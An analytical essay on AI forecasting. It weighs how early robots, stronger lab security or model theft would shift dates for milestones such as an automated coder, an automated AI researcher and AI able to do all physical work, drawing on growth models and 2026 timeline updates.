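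The past year shows that AI progress can speed up without robots. Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli reports that METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, but argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Robots have no obvious part in the acceleration under either explanation.

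### Why AI research would speed up first

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar compare how quickly AI and robotics technologies improve. The performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. At the fast end of that range, robot technology would improve faster than AI chips, so their comparison depends mainly on the figure for algorithms.

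A stronger reason is that each round of growth takes longer in robotics, since a company can copy a model almost immediately but needs years to build millions of robots. Even if each round improved both technologies equally, AI research would complete many more rounds in the same time.

Events in 2026 fit this order. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Even if that is several years too early, robots would have little time to contribute, since at most a few thousand humanoids do paid industrial work without an operator.

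Physical production could also grow a lot before it needs better robots. In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI systems direct human workers. They multiply three rough estimates:

- Individual workers could become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better management could triple output, because the best companies are about three times as productive as the average one.
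- The manual workforce could double as people whose office jobs have disappeared move into physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to ten. Ten is probably too high for an economy with today's equipment. The best companies often have better machines and easier products as well as better managers, and ten times the output would take far more materials and electricity. But even a doubling would matter for AI, and it could come sooner than robots because it needs little more than phones, cameras and willing workers. AI-directed builders might therefore finish many of the extra data centres and power plants before robots could.

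In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. One of their methods starts from US manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half of its physical capital and so could reproduce that capital in about two years. They expect AI management to shorten this by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

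Their other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and points out that outside investors could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' earnings alone would allow. Davidson and Hadshar are less definite than the one-year figure suggests, since another passage of their note says the first doublings would take a few years.

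Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. In the third stage, very small machines would build almost anything, perhaps doubling in number within days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's main evidence is that fruit fly populations can double that quickly, which shows that such growth is physically possible but not that anyone could design the machines.

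### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Binder's calculation of August 2026 is more detailed. It starts with the US government's *input-output tables* for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelmaker, for instance, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery maker buys steel. (Binder's full working uses 398 industries, because a few of the categories don't match up.)

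Binder then adds how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs, and how fast they wear out. Robots and data centres replace all the workers. The last step is to find the highest rate at which every industry could grow together if the economy reinvested everything it made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this. The condition is:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *Ax* is the part that industries use up as materials and services, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. The method finds the mix of industries that maximizes *g*.

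In a hypothetical economy with a single industry, the industry uses 50 cents of each dollar of output as materials and 10 cents to replace worn-out machines, which leaves 40 cents for new machines. If it takes 80 cents of machines to produce a dollar of output a year, the 40 cents buys enough machines to produce another 50 cents a year. The industry therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years.

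The real economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Robots would change this by lifting the limit that the workforce sets. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill think the case for runaway growth is then stronger in industry than in software, because factories can multiply by copying existing designs, while software needs new ideas to improve.

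The table gives the time the economy would take to double as Binder makes the calculation more realistic.

| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus more expensive mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
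| Plus an illustrative level of consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The delays in the table are a month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder's main result is that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. This applies to an economy that consists mainly of construction, machinery, metals and other heavy industry. Machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today.

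Binder's essay understates the effect of robot and chip costs. It calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant, but in the full calculation that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, which is still far shorter than that of any modern economy. The cost of computing is also very uncertain, since the estimate Binder uses for the computing power needed to match a human brain spans a factor of 10,000.

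The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts for using models in which adding capital never brings diminishing returns. In Binder's tables, too, doubling the number of factories always doubles output. Binder partly corrects for this by raising the cost of mining and fuel. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth without stopping it.

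A single job that robots couldn't do might also hold everything back. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out the conditions formally: the job must be essential, and automating it must be impossible or require more computing power than is available. But the paper assumes that such jobs exist rather than showing that they do. Binder expects people freed from other work to do such work for long enough that the economy could grow many times over before these jobs held it back.

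### The slower start from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that heavy industry already dominates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long it would take to build such an economy without reducing current consumption. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity output would take much longer to double, since the industry is already large and power plants are expensive to build.

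If the economy reinvested half its output and new equipment took half a year to come into use, electricity production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3 years. With less investment and longer delays, the first doubling could take nearly seven years. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Producing energy and raw materials would limit growth more than making robots would.

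This calculation counts time from the point when AI can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder thinks current systems are not close to this. If such AI arrived at the start of 2030, electricity production would double in about 2034. The calculation describes what could follow human-level AI, including a much larger supply of power and chips for later AI systems. It therefore gives no reason to expect human-level AI any sooner.

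Chip production might grow more slowly than the calculation implies. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, an online version of the calculation, suggested that chips could be the main limit because their production is so complex and takes so long to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could compensate for long delays by building more factories at once. But chips could be what AI research needs most, even if their share is small. Binder also hadn't studied chips in detail, and the model of the build-out combines them with other industries.

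### If software progress stalls

Robots would matter more if AI research ran out of cheap improvements in software. Whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed number of chips depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, measures this with the ratio *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

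If *r* is above 1, each improvement more than offsets the extra effort needed to find the next one, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down unless developers get more chips.

Estimates of *r* may be too high, because some methods work well only in large training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain comes from the larger training run. With only 10^25 operations, the new methods might match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times.

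On a logarithmic scale, this correction reduces the gain by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 for *r* would fall to about 0.9, changing the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows much less in that time than in a year. This is a guess about private data, and Davidson asks the companies to publish that data.

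Tadepalli's formula gives an optimistic estimate of the gains from adding research labour without adding chips. Under the formula, a hundred times as much labour would raise the pace of progress about 13-fold, and adding more would keep raising it without limit. In practice, researchers with too few chips might run out of useful experiments much sooner.

If software progress stalled, new chip factories and power plants would become more valuable, but robots would still take a long time to help. Suppose that capable robots arrive in 2029 and can build a chip factory in two years instead of three. The factory opens in 2031 instead of 2032, and the robots make no difference before then. If the stall came in 2028, developers would first try to get more chips from existing factories and hire more builders.

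### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think that general intelligence depends on physical experience. Rodney Brooks, the sceptic about humanoid hands, argued in his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that an intelligent system has to connect its ideas to the world through sensing and acting. For example, people learn what "slippery" means by dropping things, while a language model learns it only from text. If this view is right, AI research needs robots, and even some software milestones will have to wait for them.

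AI's record in software is strong evidence against the strongest version of the claim that AI progress waits for robots. AI systems have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, as Binder notes. Since none of this required a body, an automated coder almost certainly doesn't need physical experience, and an AI researcher that works only with software probably doesn't either.

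The argument that AI needs a body to learn is harder to dismiss for remote jobs that depend on physical judgement. A mechanical engineer working at a computer may need to know whether someone can reach a bolt with a spanner. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, but this doesn't show that AI can learn all those jobs without a body.

Even if AI needs physical experience, it may not need many robots. Videos and simulations already supply much of the training data for robots, and 500 robots could record a million hours in a year. The AI would need varied experience, good sensors and perhaps the ability to learn by trying things out. Developers could provide all of these long before factories produce robots by the million. If models keep improving at mathematics and code but still fail at jobs like the engineer's, that would be evidence for Brooks's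 view.

### Which milestones could come sooner

Better robots would hardly change when an automated coder arrives, because the remaining work is in software and the extra data centres robots could build would come too late or add too little. They could do more to speed up the arrival of an automated AI researcher, but only if it is still many years away. Robots that become common in the mid-2030s would make no difference if the automated researcher arrives in 2029. But if stalled software progress would otherwise delay it until 2040, several years of faster chip factory and power plant construction could bring it forward.

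The same limits apply to AI that can do all remote work, except that robots might also provide some of the physical experience it lacks. A modest number of robots could help with that in 2027 or 2028, so this is the one way robots might bring a software milestone forward soon.

Robots could matter most for AI that also does physical work, such as the self-sufficient population that Cotra described. Binder's build-out starts from an economy where robots already work well, though Binder accepts that a real build-out could start later. If engineers have solved the problems with robots' hands and durability by the time AI can do most mental work, and suppliers are making the parts, the build-out can begin at once. If they haven't, AI may help them finish faster, but they will still have to test the joints and build the factories.

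## How far should forecasts move?

Strong security or early robots should move most forecasts of software milestones by a few months at most. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most detailed, moved its dates by more than that three times in 2026, for reasons unrelated to security or robots. Milestones that include physical work are more sensitive, because if robots arrive two years early, some of these milestones could arrive two years early as well.

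### What the AI Futures Model leaves out

The AI Futures Model estimates when the leading developer will have an automated coder, and how quickly AI will then take over the rest of AI research and other mental work. Its inputs include the growth of computing power, the supply of human researchers and how much AI already speeds up their work. From these it calculates *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods.

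The forecasters also have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They began with a simple calculation in which the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = *T* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the current uplift, *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and *T* is the doubling time in months. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, *U* was 20, and *T* was 5. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

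The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and putting that into the formula gives September 2027. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and that gives spring 2030.

The model has no input for security, and theft by a rival wouldn't change its result because it forecasts the leader's progress. It also omits automated hardware, so robots can't speed up progress in it, and the forecasters adjust for this by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead limited the time from an automated coder to *top-expert-dominating AI*, which would at least match the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. He set the limit at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations, because automated hardware research would make a very long gap unlikely.

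The group's scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), does include theft. In it, China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% if it stole the leading US model of early 2026. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to extra computing power, so the theft would raise China's overall pace by about 25% and save it three months over a year. Chinese intelligence agencies expect to succeed only once, so they must choose between stealing that model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to reach. The theft doesn't directly change when the American leader reaches a milestone.

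### The revisions of 2026

The table gives the dates by which two of the forecasters thought an automated coder was as likely as not.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo (2026) attributed the April change mainly to progress in coding. METR had updated its measure of how long a task AI can complete, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

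Those two revised estimates are enough to explain the whole move. At the start of 2026, late 2029 was about 46 months away. If task length grows exponentially, the faster doubling cuts this to about 33 months and the lower requirement cuts another six, which moves the forecast to spring 2028.

The latest and most dramatic update is from 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. This is a demanding version of the automated AI researcher, one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

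The main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

They then tried several ways of projecting the trend. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. None of these methods includes robots or security. The group discusses theft as a consequence of its forecast. It says that if a company trains such a researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

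The update also changes the comparison with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. In November, the group put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because the earlier figures averaged many measures, while the new one covers only how much AI speeds up AI development.

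### Doubts about the new dates

Other writers accept that progress has sped up but expect later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI needs data from other fields that is slow to collect, and the METR report gives them no reason to revise that view.

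The cause of the acceleration matters too. nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger has kept adding to, that OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both jumps, with Anthropic adopting it later. In that case the jump happens once and doesn't compound. This would undermine the February 2027 estimate, which relies on AI having caused most of the acceleration, but it would weaken the straight-line projection less, because Anthropic would still be moving at the faster pace.

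Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, projections from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam found that the gap was still growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate of one every four months. The automated coder might be delayed by less than 20 months, though, because an hour of real work may be harder for AI than an hour of benchmark tasks. If so, the milestone might require a shorter task length when measured on real work.

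These disagreements are all much larger than the likely effect of security. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Over a year, a speed-up in that range would add 3.6 to 24 months of progress at the old pace.

### Milestones that need a robot

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus show how the definition of AI can make a forecast depend on robotics. To count as "weakly general", an AI has to pass a Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder "general AI" question requires it to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from its instructions.

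In October 2025, forecasters expected general AI about six years after weakly general AI. We can't attribute the whole gap to the model car requirement, because the other conditions for general AI are harder too. The forecasts predate the acceleration of 2026, so their dates are probably too late.

A single successful demonstration would satisfy the robot condition, so manufacturing robots by the million would make no difference to this forecast. Better robot hands or cleaner training demonstrations could bring it forward a lot. Assembling small parts is also the kind of precise work that benefits least from more training data alone. Robots that arrived two years early would bring general AI forward by two years if the robot condition were the last of the four to be met, but would not change the date if the Turing test were last.

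Surveys of experts are less helpful on this point. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation*, and theirs gave a 50% chance by 2116. Neither question separated mental from physical work. The 69-year gap mostly reflects how strongly people react to the wording of a question. Robotics can't explain it, since a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

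The AI Futures Project's milestones avoid this problem by covering only mental work. Mowshowitz recommends that forecasters also say whether they are predicting when a capable AI will exist or when it will affect the physical world. Robots could bring the second date forward without changing the first.

### A faster signal from pretraining

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

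*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI needs about five months to match the improvement of the previous three years.

AI as a whole isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast, because pretraining had contributed unusually little beforehand. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, also points out that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

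OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period better reflects the underlying trend. From GPT-3.5 to November 2026, the two lines give an average fall of nearly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate.

Broader measures of ability haven't shown a similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch. There are also doubts about the data. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used a small test sample, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

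There is no reliable way to convert the fall in loss into months, but a small lasting effect on overall progress would outweigh the accelerants. If better pretraining raised the overall pace by 20% for a year, developers would gain 2.4 months, which would cancel a year-long 20% security slowdown.

### What the accelerants would change

The table below uses invented starting dates. An automated AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, AI that can do all remote work at the end of 2030, and AI that can do all physical work at the end of 2035. The other assumptions are:

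- Strong security slows the leader throughout 2027, and the leader then returns to its normal pace.
- A theft in early 2027 cuts the rival's lag from seven months to one, but the rival doesn't overtake. The leader either carries on as before or cancels a three-month safety pause that it had planned for later that year.
- Every stage of robot development comes two years early. Robots that can work on building sites arrive at the start of 2029, and the data centres they help to build open from the start of 2030. The extra computing power raises the pace of AI progress by 17%, the generous figure used earlier for faster construction.
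- Robots are the last thing needed for all physical work, and their development doesn't depend on the date of the other two milestones.

A plus sign means that the milestone arrives later, and a minus sign that it arrives sooner.

| Case | Automated AI researcher | All remote work | All physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security slows the leader by 5% | +0.6 months | +0.6 months | 0 |
| Security slows the leader by 20% | +2.4 months | +2.4 months | 0 |
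| Theft, leader carries on as before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, leader cancels its pause | −3 months | −3 months | 0 |
| Robots arrive two years early | 0 | −1.7 months | −24 months |

The security rows assume that companies adopt strong protections almost immediately, which is unlikely. A slowdown that begins in 2029 can't delay an automated researcher that arrives in 2027. It could delay AI that does all remote work, but only if that AI arrives as late as the table assumes. Lifland and colleagues think it might arrive before 2028, in which case the 1.7 months from early robots would disappear too.

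The last column depends on the assumption that capable robots will arrive after AI has the mental abilities needed for physical work. If the robots were ready by 2029, the date for physical work would depend on AI's mental abilities, and a 20% security slowdown would delay that milestone by the full 2.4 months. Getting the robots even earlier would then make little difference. Advanced AI would probably also help engineers design better robots, so some of any delay to AI would carry over to the robots.

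Theft could matter more for physical work than the table shows. Suppose China has the robots and factories but lacks the AI to run them, while the United States has the AI but few robots. A theft that brings China the AI six months sooner could bring the first full automation of physical work forward by up to six months. The theft wouldn't have this effect if US companies sold China access to the AI or bought Chinese robots themselves.

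### Small shifts and wide ranges

In August, Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, a range of a little over three years. Halstead's range was 23 years and Lifland's was more than 43. Their median dates were up to 26 months apart. A shift of two or three months is small compared with these ranges and the differences between the medians.

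Better security can lower the chance that an automated coder arrives early. In Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance of one rises from 10% to 50% between January and November 2027. If it rises evenly, a 20% slowdown from the start of the year would lower the chance of one by November from 50% to about 42%, and a 5% slowdown would lower it to 48%. Lifland's forecast spreads the probability over many more years, so the 20% slowdown would lower the chance of one by January 2030 only from 50% to about 47%. Security should therefore change forecasts more for people who are confident that AI will arrive soon, provided companies adopt it in time.

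For physical milestones, a two-year shift is large even compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. Cotra estimated that a self-sufficient AI population would become more likely than not five years after it became possible. If a lack of robots is what would delay such a population, having them two years early would cover two fifths of that gap.
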